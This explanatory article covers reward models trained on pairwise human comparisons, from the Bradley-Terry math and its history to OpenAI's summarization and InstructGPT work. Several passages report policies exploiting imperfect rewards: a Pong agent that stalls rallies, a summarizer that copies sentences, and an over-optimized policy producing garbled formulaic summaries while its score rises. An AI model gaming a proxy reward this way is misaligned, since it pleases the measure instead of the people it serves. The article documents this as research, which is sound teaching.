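# Reward models trained on pairwise human comparisons

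## How choices between two answers become a score

A reward model is a neural network that scores an AI system's answers. It is mainly used to train language models, the systems behind chatbots. The text given to a language model is called the prompt, and the text it produces is called the response. A program can check an arithmetic answer or run tests on code, but it can't check in the same way whether a poem is good or an explanation is clear. People can still read two responses and pick the one they like better. Training on many of these choices lets a reward model score any response, including those nobody has judged.

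The score then becomes the target of further training. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, because they treat it as a rule that assigns a probability to every possible response. Reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a system tries things out and repeats what earned a high reward, makes high-scoring responses more likely. The whole process, from human choices to reward model to trained policy, is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In a video game the program supplies the reward, but in RLHF developers learn it from people's preferences, as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method. People often prefer different responses, but the standard reward model represents all their preferences with a single number per response.

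### One comparison record

Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, of a course based on the textbook, gives a typical item of training data. It has three fields.

| Field | Content |
| --- | --- |
| Prompt | A request to explain in one sentence why the sky is blue |
| Winning response | A sentence on Rayleigh scattering: molecules in the air scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones |
| Losing response | A sentence to the effect that light interacts with the atmosphere "and stuff" and that it is basically physics |

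A rater, meaning a person who judges responses, saw both sentences and chose the first. The record does not include who the rater was, what instructions they had read, or why they chose that sentence. It is both more accurate and more formal than the other, and either quality could have been the reason. This missing information is hidden context, which affected the choice but never reaches the reward model.

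Some collection interfaces ask raters for more than a choice between two answers. Lambert's *Lecture 8* shows a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale that forces the rater to lean one way. Almost all developers still reduce the rating to a winner and a loser before they train on it.

### The formula and the loss

Getting from choices to scores takes an assumption about how the two relate. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every option a positive strength $p$ and sets the chance that option $i$ beats option $j$ equal to $i$'s share of their combined strength:

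$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}$$

An option of strength 3 beats an option of strength 1 three times in four. Neural networks put out negative numbers as well as positive ones, so reward models work with a score $r$ and define the strength as $p = e^{r}$. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{r_i}$ gives

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}} = \sigma(r_i - r_j)$$

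where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. It returns one half at zero and approaches 1 for large positive numbers. The two scores enter the formula only through their difference, the score gap.

To build the network that produces $r$, developers usually take an existing language model and add a small layer on top. The layer takes the model's internal state at the end of the prompt and response, and returns a single number. The same network scores the winner and the loser, one after the other. Training then looks for the network weights that make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which is the same as making the following loss as small as possible on average over the records:

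$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{winner}} - r_{\text{loser}})$$

The logarithm is the natural one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences. Logistic regression is an ordinary statistical method, and here a very large network computes the rewards.

Suppose the reward model scores one response 1.2 and another 0.2. The gap is 1, and $\sigma(1)$ is 0.73, so the model predicts that a rater will choose the first response 73% of the time. The loss is $-\log 0.73$, or 0.31, if the rater chooses the first response, and $-\log 0.27$, or 1.31, if the rater chooses the second.

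Differentiating the loss shows what one record does to the scores. The derivative is $-(1 - \sigma(\text{gap}))$ for the winner's score and the same number with a plus sign for the loser's. Training moves against the derivative. Each record therefore raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's, with equal force, and the force is greater the less probable the result was. In the example the force is 0.27 when the favourite wins and 0.73 when it loses. (Training changes the weights of the network and not the two scores directly, so the scores of similar responses move as well. That is how the reward model comes to have opinions about text that no rater has seen.)

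If a hundred raters judge this same pair and 73 prefer the favourite, their records widen the gap with a total force of 73 × 0.27, or about 20. The other 27 records narrow it with a force of 27 × 0.73, also about 20. The two forces cancel, so training leaves the gap at 1. If the raters had split evenly, the gap would have closed to zero, and if 90 had preferred the favourite, it would have grown to 2.2. More disagreement therefore produces a smaller gap. But the gap is 1 whether each rater was a little unsure, or 73 were certain of one response and 27 were certain of the other.

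When raters are unanimous, the formula allows the gap between two scores to grow without limit. The classical remedy is to require that, however the items are divided into two groups, each group contains an item that has beaten one in the other. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) takes this condition from work of the 1950s. A football league meets it after enough matches. Data for language models generally do not, because the items are typically unique prompt–response pairs, as *ResponseRank* (2025) notes, and an item that wins its only comparison has no losses. The scores are instead limited by short training and by the network's use of the same weights for all comparisons. Lambert reports that developers usually go through the data only once, to avoid overfitting.

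### A scale without a zero

Adding 100 to both scores in the example gives 101.2 and 100.2. The gap is still 1, so the prediction stays at 73% and the loss doesn't change. The data therefore cannot determine where zero lies. *From Approximation to Emergence* includes a short proof that the constant may even differ between prompts, because each record compares responses to the same prompt.

No score marks the point at which a response becomes acceptable, because even when both responses are bad, one has to win and its score goes up. A response that scores 3 on a question about tax law is also not necessarily better than one that scores 1 on a request for a poem. Statisticians who need definite numbers impose a convention, such as requiring all scores to add up to zero. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) explains that this works only if a chain of comparisons connects every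 item to every other. For RLHF, *ResponseRank* draws the weaker conclusion that scores are comparable where similar training comparisons link the items.

The gap between two answers' scores determines the predicted probability that a rater will prefer the higher-scoring one. That probability is 73% for a gap of 1 and 88% for a gap of 2, so doubling every score would change the model's predictions.

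### What the policy does with the score

Training the policy on the score alone would be risky. *From Approximation to Emergence* calls the reward model's inference "underdetermined outside the coverage of the data", and reinforcement learning searches for high scores wherever it can find them. It may find them in strange text that no rater ever compared with anything, where the score is little better than a guess. RLHF therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting point. In Lambert's notation the policy $\pi$ maximises

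$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[r(x, y)\right] - \beta \, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is a response that the policy produces, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model from which training started. $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the logarithm of the ratio of each response's probability under the policy to its probability under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. It is zero if the policy has not changed. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly the penalty discourages change, and the penalty as a whole is called the KL limit.

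The KL limit has a second effect, which matters when raters disagree. For a given prompt, the policy that maximises the formula gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$. Take the responses with scores 1.2 and 0.2 again and suppose the starting model produced them equally often. With $\beta$ at 1, the favourite becomes $e^{1}$, or 2.7, times as frequent as the other, so that it makes up 73% of the two, exactly its win rate among raters. With $\beta$ at 0.1 the ratio is $e^{10}$, about 22,000 to one. The response that 27% of raters preferred has then practically disappeared from the policy's output, although the reward model represented their share correctly. (A constant added to every score multiplies all these weights by the same factor and cancels, so the missing zero does not alter which policy is best.)

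### From handwriting to roast pork

Deriving a scale from choices is an older idea than neural networks. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone wanted to measure qualities that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of handwriting. An observer who compares the same two specimens on different days will sometimes reach different verdicts. Thurstone attributed this to the observer's impression of each specimen, which fluctuates around a typical value. He defined the scale so that these fluctuations follow a bell curve. The distance between two specimens can then be calculated from the share of judgments in which one beats the other, and a share near one half means they are close together. He, too, noted that the scale's zero point is arbitrary.

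Thurstone's law described one person judging the same pair many times, but RLHF data nearly always come from groups. To apply the law to a group in which each person judges a pair once, Thurstone had to assume that impressions vary across people much as they vary within one person. He thought this assumption was safe "if the group is not split in some curious way" by prejudices about particular elements of the items being compared.

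The mathematician Ernst Zermelo published the formula with strengths in the late 1920s, for chess tournaments. The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry derived it independently in 1952. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, traces his interest to taste tests, where there is no natural measuring scale and tasters tire, so they judge more easily with few samples at a time. The formula uses a logistic curve where Thurstone used a bell curve, but in practice the fitted results are usually very similar.

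Hamilton and colleagues collect more than twenty ways to arrive at the formula. One of the simplest starts from betting odds. If A beats B at two to one and B beats C at three to one, then A should beat C at six to one. Assuming that odds multiply this way for all triples, and that each item has a single strength, gives the Bradley–Terry model. It also rules out circles in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the absence of circles among the model's assumptions, along with the assumptions that a single number determines preferences and that it makes no difference which rater answers. It adds that real preferences often violate these assumptions.

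A small example from the 1952 paper, which Bradley retells, already shows the difficulty with raters. Two judges tasted roast pork from pigs on three diets, and each compared every pair of diets five times.

| Diet | Wins with judge 1 (of 10) | Wins with judge 2 (of 10) | Wins in total (of 20) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| 2 | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| 3 | 7 | 3 | 10 |

Judge 1 strongly disliked pork from the first diet, and judge 2 liked it best. Pooling the judges ranks the diets by total wins, which amounts to a vote. The totals were so close that a test for any difference between the diets gave a chi-square value of 1.07, less than chance produces on average. A test that allowed each judge separate strengths gave 9.58, just past the usual threshold for significance. Bradley concluded that the large overall effect was due to the judges' disagreement. Thirty tastings are not much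 evidence about pork, but they show how one set of strengths can average two clear and opposite tastes into near indifference.

Bradley and Terry could see this because they had kept the judges' names. They could also test the formula, because the same few products were compared repeatedly. In Bradley's long experience with food and consumer tests, it usually fitted well. When it failed, one product often had some characteristic that the others lacked. Both checks are harder with a dataset in which almost every item is new and the rater is anonymous. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) notes that the classical theory deals mostly with a list of players and does not directly cover one network that has to score all prompts and responses.

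### Robots and video games, 2017

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), from the AI companies OpenAI and DeepMind, brought the method to deep neural networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They worked with simulated robots and Atari video games, so raters compared two clips of the system's behaviour instead of two text responses. Each clip lasted between one and two seconds, and raters took three to five seconds on average to answer. The two clips usually began in different situations.

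Three processes ran at the same time. The policy acted in the simulation and trained on the predicted reward. The software cut pairs of clips from the policy's behaviour and sent them to a person. The reward model kept refitting to all the answers so far. It predicted a reward for every moment, added these up over each clip, and put the difference between the two sums into the Bradley–Terry formula. The rater gave only one answer per pair, so the reward model had to learn from that answer which moments in the clips were good.

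Raters could choose the left clip, choose the right clip, call a tie, or answer "can't tell". Each stored record contained the two clips and a pair of weights. A clear choice put all the weight on one clip, while a tie put half on each, which makes the loss smallest when the two predicted sums are equal. The team left "can't tell" answers out of the dataset. In the instructions for one task, in which a pole should point upwards, the team told raters to expect many ties, when the pole had fallen in both clips, and many "can't tell" answers, when the pole was off the screen.

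The researchers also altered the formula to allow for mistakes, reasoning that people have some constant rate of error, which does not fall to zero even when the right choice is obvious. They assumed that the rater answers at random in 10% of cases, which changes the predicted probability from $\sigma(\text{gap})$ to $0.9\,\sigma(\text{gap}) + 0.05$ and keeps it between 5% and 95%. This limits the effect of a single mistaken answer. Under the plain formula, a rater who picks the clip scored 10 points lower causes a loss of 10. With the allowance, the loss is about 3 and hardly grows even if the gap does.

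For each of eight simulated robot tasks, 700 human comparisons of clips were enough to train a policy nearly as well as ordinary reinforcement learning on the task's true reward, which the experimenters knew but the policy never saw. The experimenters also tested an artificial rater that always chose the clip with the higher true reward. Depending on the task, human answers ranged from half as efficient as the artificial ones to equally efficient. On a four-legged robot task they did better, apparently because the instructions told people to favour clips in which the robot stood upright. The human results come from single runs, and one of the paper's authors did the rating for two tasks.

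The Atari games took 5,500 queries each and went less well. The policy learned something on most of them, but on Qbert, where short clips are confusing, it failed to get past the first level with human feedback. In the most striking result, the researchers themselves answered 900 queries in under an hour and taught a one-legged robot to do backflips and land upright. It is hard to write a formula for this behaviour, and there was no true reward to compare the result with.

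A reward model can fail when the policy moves away from the data. In another experiment, Christiano and colleagues collected all comparisons at the beginning, and the reward model captured only part of the true reward. In Pong, this sometimes produced a player that avoided losing points but never tried to win any, and the rallies repeated endlessly. They concluded that people have to keep comparing behavior while the policy trains, so that the comparisons cover what the policy currently does. The KL limit in RLHF for language models addresses the same weakness by keeping the policy near the responses that the comparisons cover.

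### Why comparisons and not ratings

People who mark answers out of ten do not share a unit. One rater's 7 is another's 5, and the same rater may be stricter at some times than at others. Thurstone had noticed that someone in a generous mood sees more excellence in both handwriting specimens at once. In a comparison this generosity largely cancels, just as a constant added to both scores cancels in the score gap. Marks would seem simpler, though, and would provide the zero that comparisons lack.

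Christiano and colleagues used comparisons mainly because they found it much easier for people to provide consistent comparisons than consistent absolute scores. They report this from experience, and the paper doesn't measure that consistency. They did test which kind of data a network learns from more easily. They replaced the human with a perfect source that gave the exact total reward of each clip, fitted one reward model to those numbers and another to comparisons, and compared how well the resulting policies performed. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks. The paper says this is probably because the size of the rewards varied a great deal, which makes it harder to predict the exact number than to predict which clip is better. On the Atari games, where they had reduced the rewards to little more than their sign, the two methods performed clearly differently on individual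 games, but neither was consistently ahead.

The case for comparisons is therefore good but incomplete. It rests on a plausible claim about people and on a training advantage that depended on the task. A comparison also doesn't record how good the responses are or how strongly the person prefers one, so two excellent responses produce the same kind of record as two dreadful ones. According to Lambert, developers currently train on the comparisons and keep ratings separately.

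Clip length also mattered. Training on single frames instead of clips would have required considerably more comparisons for the same result. With very short clips, raters spent most of their time working out what was happening, while beyond a certain length, rating time grew linearly with clip length. The team chose roughly the shortest clip length in that linear range.

### One goal for each task

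The assumption of a 10% error rate makes sense only if comparisons have a correct answer, and in the 2017 experiments they did. Contractors received written instructions with a goal for each task, often with a rule for close cases. One robot's first priority was to move its centre to the right, and if the two clips were about equal on that, the one with the higher centre won. Another robot simply had to move to the right as fast as possible. Contractors had to play each Atari game for five minutes before rating it. A rater who preferred a robot moving left had made a mistake, and the true reward in the simulator could confirm it. When human answers on the Atari games worked less well than artificial ones, Christiano and colleagues considered errors, inconsistency between contractors, and the uneven pace of labelling as explanations, but not differences in what the contractors wanted.

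The same instructions contain an exception, for the driving game Enduro. One version told raters to reward the car for passing as many others as it could. A second version, for an experiment on new behaviours, told them to reward it for staying level with the other cars and to count passing as bad. A clip of the car overtaking should therefore win under the first version and lose under the second, even if no rater makes a mistake. The team trained a separate reward model for each goal, so the two sets of answers were never mixed. A prompt such as a request for advice has no such instructions. If raters judge the responses by different standards, their answers all go into one dataset unless the developers first train the raters towards a common standard, as researchers working on text summaries soon tried to do.

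## Summaries of Reddit posts and the training of raters, 2019–2020

In 2019, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI extended the method from robots and games to text. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, they trained a version of the language model GPT-2 on four writing tasks. Two tasks involved continuing a passage of fiction in a certain style, and 5,000 human comparisons were enough for good results. The other two involved summarizing news articles and summarizing posts on the discussion site Reddit, where people often end a long post with a short version marked "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read). The team used up to 60,000 comparisons for the summary tasks. The raters liked the resulting summaries, but the researchers were dissatisfied with them.

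### Raters who rewarded copying

The company Scale AI supplied the raters. They read a post and four summaries and picked the best one, so a rater who guessed would match somebody else's choice 25% of the time. Two of the paper's authors later answered a sample of the same tasks. On the Reddit posts, an author and a rater picked the same summary 38% of the time, two raters 46% of the time, and two authors 61% of the time. (The paper's main text gives 46% as the figure for authors and raters, but the detailed table in the appendix assigns it to pairs of raters.)

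The raters thus agreed with each other somewhat more than with the people who had set the task. They rewarded copying, and the trained policy copied whole sentences from Reddit posts 71% of the time and from news articles 98% of the time. Raters preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 96% of the Reddit posts, and they liked the first three sentences of the post even better as a summary. The team disagreed with the raters in a blog post, OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences* (2019), saying that the human summaries were accurate and captured the overall message better.

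The instructions told raters to penalise information that did not appear in the post, but did not mention copying. A copied sentence is usually true, and OpenAI found 26 of 30 Reddit summaries from the copying policy accurate, against 8 of 30 from a model trained to imitate human summaries. Copying is also quick to check, and OpenAI suspected that raters who wanted to work fast followed the rule "if the summary copies, then select it."

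Scale's quality control did not prevent this. The company mixed in test items on which several of its trusted raters agreed, and removed freelancers who did badly on them. A freelancer could pass by sharing the trusted raters' habits, even if the researchers disagreed with those habits. Scale only sometimes checked answers against the researchers' labels. The raters also worked while the policy trained, answering each request in about half an hour, and the team often noticed a drop in quality only after a training run had finished.

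The reward model learned what the raters chose, as intended. The fault was in their choices, and a better network would have learned that fault more faithfully. Ziegler and colleagues decided to collect future comparisons in large batches, which leaves time to inspect them. They also suggested asking raters to describe a summary's faults, because two people who disagree about which fault is worst may still agree that both are real. Scores out of ten had already failed in an earlier version of the task, partly because they drifted as raters got used to the changing policy.

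### How the 2020 team trained its raters

The follow-up project still used comparisons, but raters compared two summaries instead of four, and the researchers redesigned the raters' job around this task. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) aimed to produce the best possible summaries of fewer than 48 tokens (words or pieces of words) "according to our judgments". They hired raters because they could not make enough comparisons themselves, so a good rater was someone who made the same choices the researchers would have made.

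The researchers wrote the instructions only after comparing many summaries themselves, hiring a few raters and discussing the disagreements. They recruited raters through the freelancing site Upwork and two labelling companies, Scale and Lionbridge. According to OpenAI's blog post *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, about 80 contractors worked on the project for an hourly wage, regardless of how many summaries they judged, which removed one reason to hurry. New raters went through paid training on a shared set of summaries, and for some comparisons they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The team kept those who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough.

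The instructions listed six qualities of a good summary and gave more weight to those at the top:

1. Essence: it represents the post well.
2. Clarity: it is easy to read and expresses ideas clearly.
3. Accuracy: it contains the same information as the post.
4. Purpose: it serves the same purpose as the post.
5. Concision: it is short and to the point.
6. Style: it is written like the post.

The instructions stated that there were no firm rules for weighing a summary's clarity against its inaccuracies, and that raters would learn to do this through practice and feedback. Raters therefore learned much of the standard from examples.

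For each comparison, the rater first read both summaries without the post and wrote down what they thought each one meant. This brings out ambiguities that a reader who already knows the story would miss. The rater then read the post and compared the summaries on a nine-point scale, from confident that one was better to confident that the other was.

OpenAI's *Code for "Learning to summarize from human feedback"* (2020) includes a sample record. In the post, a driver asks how to get the speed of a car that hit theirs investigated. The rater wrote "Unclear what happened" about the human-written summary but still chose it over a summary from one of the policies, with a confidence of 8. The record also includes a code for the rater, the batch number, and the source of each summary, but the loss function used only the winning and losing summaries.

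Each comparison usually went to only one rater, but 10% to 20% of each rater's questions came from a shared pool. The researchers used the pool to compare raters, and showed raters cases on which they had disagreed. The researchers also occasionally answered questions themselves, held office hours and video calls, and ran a chat room where raters could discuss hard cases. They dismissed the raters who performed worst.

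Standards can still shift as people gain experience and new people join. To detect this, the researchers included in most batches some comparisons between human-written summaries and summaries from a model trained only by imitation. If raters began to favour one side more often, their criteria had probably moved. How often they favoured each side stayed roughly constant. This check would catch a lasting change in the group's average, but not one that comes and goes within a working day. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers this second possibility, asking whether changes in a rater's state during the work could systematically distort the labels.

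### Agreement before and after

The finished dataset has 64,832 comparisons. On a subset that researchers also judged, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time (±2 points), and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time (±4 points). The difference may be due to chance.

Random guessing would produce 50% agreement with two summaries and 25% with four, so the raw figures from the two projects are hard to compare. A rough correction is to divide the improvement over guessing by the largest improvement possible. This gives (38 − 25) / (100 − 25), or 17%, for 38% agreement with four options, and (77 − 50) / (100 − 50), or 54%, for 77% agreement with two.

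| Pair of judges | 2019 agreement (four options) | 2019 corrected | 2020 agreement (two options) | 2020 corrected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rater and researcher | 38% | 17% | 77% | 54% |
| Two raters | 46% | 28% | 72% | 44% |
| Two researchers | 61% | 48% | 73% | 46% |

The summaries came from different models in the two years, and the 72% covers the whole training set, so small differences in the table mean little. The large difference is in the first row. In 2019, raters agreed with researchers much less often than researchers agreed with each other, but in 2020 they agreed with researchers about as often. Agreement among researchers was about the same in both years. Training and selecting raters improved their agreement with researchers, as Stiennon and colleagues had intended.

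Even so, the researchers, who had written the instructions, disagreed on more than a quarter of these pairs. When they discussed comparisons, agreement rose to about 95%. Discussion can reveal an overlooked error or lead one person to give way on a matter of taste, and the percentage does not separate the two. Discussion also raised agreement from 63% to about 85% among annotators for *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), a test of reward models on long research reports. Where they still disagreed, they reasoned that each response might have its own advantages and discarded the case, so the remaining data show more consensus than the annotators reached.

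### One label or three

Where enough raters had judged the same pair, the majority of three matched the researchers 77% of the time, compared with 72% for a single rater. If each rater had an independent 72% chance of matching, the majority would have matched 81% of the time. The gain was smaller, probably because every rater was about equally likely to choose either summary in some pairs, and voting doesn't help with those. The researchers' own verdicts also varied.

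Stiennon and colleagues collected one label for most pairs so they could cover as many pairs as possible. With three labels per pair, the same work would have covered a third as many. They found that the reward model's accuracy rose by about 1.1 percentage points with each doubling of the data, so cutting the number of pairs to a third should lower accuracy by about 1.7 points. Cleaner labels might have made up for that loss, but Stiennon and colleagues did not report a direct test. One label per pair has remained common. *ResponseRank* used a dataset with four labels per pair and kept one at random to imitate "typical RLHF data collection".

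An agreement rate of 72% could mean that every pair has a favourite, chosen by 83% of raters. It could also mean that raters are unanimous on 44% of pairs and evenly split on the rest, so that more than half the pairs have no favourite. Distinguishing these cases requires repeated labels for the same pair, such as those in the shared pool.

The team also tried filtering the data after collecting them. Leaving out low-confidence labels made the reward model less accurate, and leaving out the raters who agreed least with others did not help either. The paper doesn't explain this in detail, but a possible reason, given how the loss works, is that doubtful labels that are right 60% of the time still move the scores in the right direction on balance. Removing them also removes the evidence that the pairs are close.

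More labels cancel out raters' errors only if the raters don't share the same bias. In 2019 many raters preferred copied text, so more of their labels would have strengthened that preference in the reward model. By 2020 the researchers had trained the raters and dismissed the weakest, so the remaining errors came mostly from real uncertainty about which summary was better. Without such preparation, more data can help very little. In experiments for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a family of reward models, adding 12 million uncurated pairs to a small seed set barely improved the result, while adding curated pairs kept improving it.

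The researchers used raters' confidence when choosing between finished reward models. For each rater, they estimated the confidence level above which that person would agree with the researchers 80% of the time, and they tested candidate models only on labels above that level. They trained the reward model on lower-confidence labels as well.

### Seven raters and a wedding dress

Stiennon and colleagues print one hard comparison, picked from ten that had divided the raters. The post is by a woman who is engaged and is supposed to look at wedding dresses on Friday. Her mother left when she was 14, and she is afraid that she will cry about not having a mother and offend her future mother-in-law, who is coming along. She also has trouble with her bridal party: her best friend lives out of state and has little time, and her sister feels entitled to be maid of honour although they aren't close.

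In summary A, the poster has doubts about trying on wedding dresses and about the bridal party's ability to get things done. In summary B, she only thinks she will turn into a "blubbering baby" and offend her mother-in-law. The researchers considered A inaccurate because she never says outright that she has doubts about trying on dresses. They considered B entirely accurate but thought it missed the gist of the post. Four raters chose A and three chose B.

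The instructions put essence first and accuracy third, which favours A. But they also told raters that there were no fixed rules for trading one quality against another, and raters who preferred B could argue that a summary should not attribute to someone a doubt she didn't express. The two groups may have disagreed without either misreading anything. If all seven votes entered the training data, the reward model would fit them best with a score gap of 0.29 in favour of A. If only one rater labelled the pair, the dataset would record a win for A or B depending on who that rater was. In both cases, the criterion behind each choice is hidden context, meaning that it affects the label but isn't recorded in the data.

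### What the reward model learned

The team trained reward models of seven sizes, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the model's size raised accuracy by about 1.8 percentage points, while doubling the data raised it by 1.1. The model with 6.7 billion parameters was nearly as accurate as a single human rater. On summaries from one of the imitation-trained models, it agreed with researchers 78% of the time, as often as raters did. A group of at least three raters agreed with researchers 84% of the time.

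The reward model was also sensitive to meaning. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, so that the wrong person left or lied, the model scored the original higher 97% of the time. Scores from metrics that count shared words would hardly change after such a swap.

The reward model's clearest weakness was in judging edits that shortened a summary. Raters edited summaries to improve them, and other raters compared each edited version with the original without knowing which was which. These raters chose the edited version 84.1% of the time, and the reward model scored it higher 82.8% of the time. When the edit shortened the summary, the raters chose it 76.4% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. (A table in the appendix gives 76.2% and 66.0%.) When the edit lengthened the summary, both figures were about 89%.

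The bias toward longer summaries began with the raters. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) repeated the project with openly available models and examined its data in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*. The median winning summary was 32 tokens long and the median losing one was 30. This preference is not necessarily a mistake, since a rater who puts essence first and concision fifth will often choose the summary that includes more. But the preference was stronger in the reward model. For pairs of summaries from the larger imitation-trained model, always choosing the longer one would match a rater's choice 57% of the time and the reward model's 60% of the time.

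Training the policy then amplified the preference for longer summaries, and according to OpenAI the summaries grew to the maximum length allowed. Raters preferred the larger policy's summaries to human-written ones about 70% of the time. To measure the effect of length, the researchers fitted a logistic regression that predicted each choice from the source of the two summaries and the ratio of their lengths. When they set the lengths equal, the figure fell to 65%, so most of the large improvement remained. A policy with 1.3 billion parameters beat the human-written summaries 61% of the time, while a model ten times its size, trained only to imitate them, did so 43% of the time.

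### Too much optimization

The KL penalty kept the policies behind these results fairly close to the starting model. To see what happens further away, Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies against an earlier reward model with weaker and weaker penalties. At first, raters liked the summaries more as the reward model's score rose, but then quality fell while the score kept rising.

The most extreme policy wrote nearly all its summaries to one pattern. Its summary of a post by a 28-year-old man who would like to learn gymnastics begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby". A complaint about long-term fitness progress follows, with the misspelling "thoght wise", and the summary ends with a plea for help changing a "dumbass" policy. Summaries of posts about landlords, roommates and partners contain similar stubborn culprits, misspellings and pleas of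 "pls halp". The summaries are long but still convey the rough gist of the posts.

Some of this looks like an exaggeration of traits that had won comparisons. About two thirds of the posts concern relationships, and many ask for advice, so a good summary often ends with a question. The smaller reward model had over-learned this pattern. On posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where people don't ask for advice, it usually scored a human-written summary higher after the researchers added "What should I do?" to the end. The larger model mostly avoided this mistake, but in about four cases out of ten it still scored a post's title higher when the title appeared twice.

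The divergence from the starting model was about 250 for the extreme policy, and 14 and 18 for the two that the team finally used. Even a divergence of 14 means that a typical summary is about a million times more probable under the policy than under the starting model, because modest changes in the probability of each token multiply across the dozens of tokens in a summary. Too much optimization can also reduce quality when the score is not learned. When the researchers selected summaries by ROUGE, a standard measure of word overlap with a human-written summary, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than with the reward model.

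### What high agreement proves

The 77% agreement rate between raters and researchers is partly a result of the hiring process, because the researchers trained raters to agree with them and dismissed those who agreed least. The rate is good evidence that the comparisons reflect the researchers' idea of a good summary, but weak evidence that untrained readers would share that idea.

The same raters also judged the final policies. In a comment on the LessWrong discussion *Learning to Summarize with Human Feedback* (2020), the blogger nostalgebraist compared this to testing a model on its training data, since a model tuned to someone's choices will please that person more than a model that was not. Ziegler and colleagues had called the practice "perilous" a year earlier, with good reason, as their copying policy had scored very well with its own raters. In 2020, raters agreed with researchers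 on 73% of the final evaluations. This agreement makes another hidden shortcut like copying unlikely, but it is not a check by anyone outside the project.

Agreement also depends on which pairs raters compare. In the 2020 data, it ranged from about 65% for the weakest raters comparing two summaries from the same policy to about 85% for the best raters comparing a model's summary with a human one. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) studies this using the comparisons with repeated labels. In one example, all 22 raters prefer a clear account of a relationship to a garbled one. In another, two sensible summaries of a question about a road trip get 11 votes each. Agreement is higher in the first example because one of the summaries is bad, not because the raters are more competent.

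Gooding and Mansoor trained a reward model on each of four sets of 2,000 comparisons: those with the highest rater agreement, those with the lowest, a mixture that matched the spread of agreement in the original data, and a random sample. The model trained on the mixture was the most accurate on held-out comparisons, and the one trained on the low-agreement set was clearly the worst. Gooding and Mansoor then compared the models' scores with experts' ratings of news summaries. The table gives the rank correlations, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

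| Training set | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Mixture | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random sample | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

Training on the high-agreement set taught the model to recognise factual errors, but was less useful for teaching it to judge which content matters, the quality that divided the raters over the wedding dress. A developer who keeps only unanimous comparisons may therefore get a reward model that is good mainly at the easier judgements. The details call for some caution because the held-out comparisons were themselves a random sample, which favours training sets with a similar spread. The correlations are also probably noisy, since the mixture and the random sample were much alike, as the authors acknowledge,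 yet scored 0.35 and 0.69 for factual consistency. The poor result of the low-agreement set is firmer, since it came last on every measure. A single label on an 11–11 pair contains almost no information about which summary is better.

People may split evenly between two summaries because they want different things from a summary, or because they have no settled preference and pick one only because the task requires it. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that researchers should find out which is the case before deciding how to combine the answers. The 2020 procedure did not require this, because the researchers' judgment was the standard and any departure from it counted against the rater.

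Researchers' labels are a defensible gold standard for summaries of Reddit posts. Stiennon and colleagues wrote that where people may disagree about what a model should do, researchers' labels are probably the wrong standard, and developers should hire raters from the groups that the technology affects. Their own raters were not a sample of those groups. Of the 21 who answered a voluntary survey, 45% were American and 30% Filipino, and none was over 60.

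## InstructGPT and ranked answers from a small group of contractors, 2022

Customers of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 asked it for advertisements, rap lyrics, emails and answers to questions. GPT-3 had learned to continue text from the internet, and a likely continuation of a request is often another request. When researchers asked it in French for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece, it wrote three more story assignments. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used RLHF to make GPT-3 carry out such requests, and named the resulting models InstructGPT.

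### From one kind of text to any request

The six qualities OpenAI had listed for a good summary are little help in judging replies to "List five ideas for how to regain enthusiasm for my career", one of the paper's sample prompts. Only 4% of the customers' prompts asked for summaries, while nearly half asked for original writing, 12% were open questions and 11% asked for ideas.

The contractors who judged the responses had not written the prompts, so they had to infer as well as they could what each writer wanted. They skipped very unclear prompts, and marked 7.9% of the reward model's training prompts as ambiguous, 7.7% as requests for opinions and 1.1% as requests for moral judgement.

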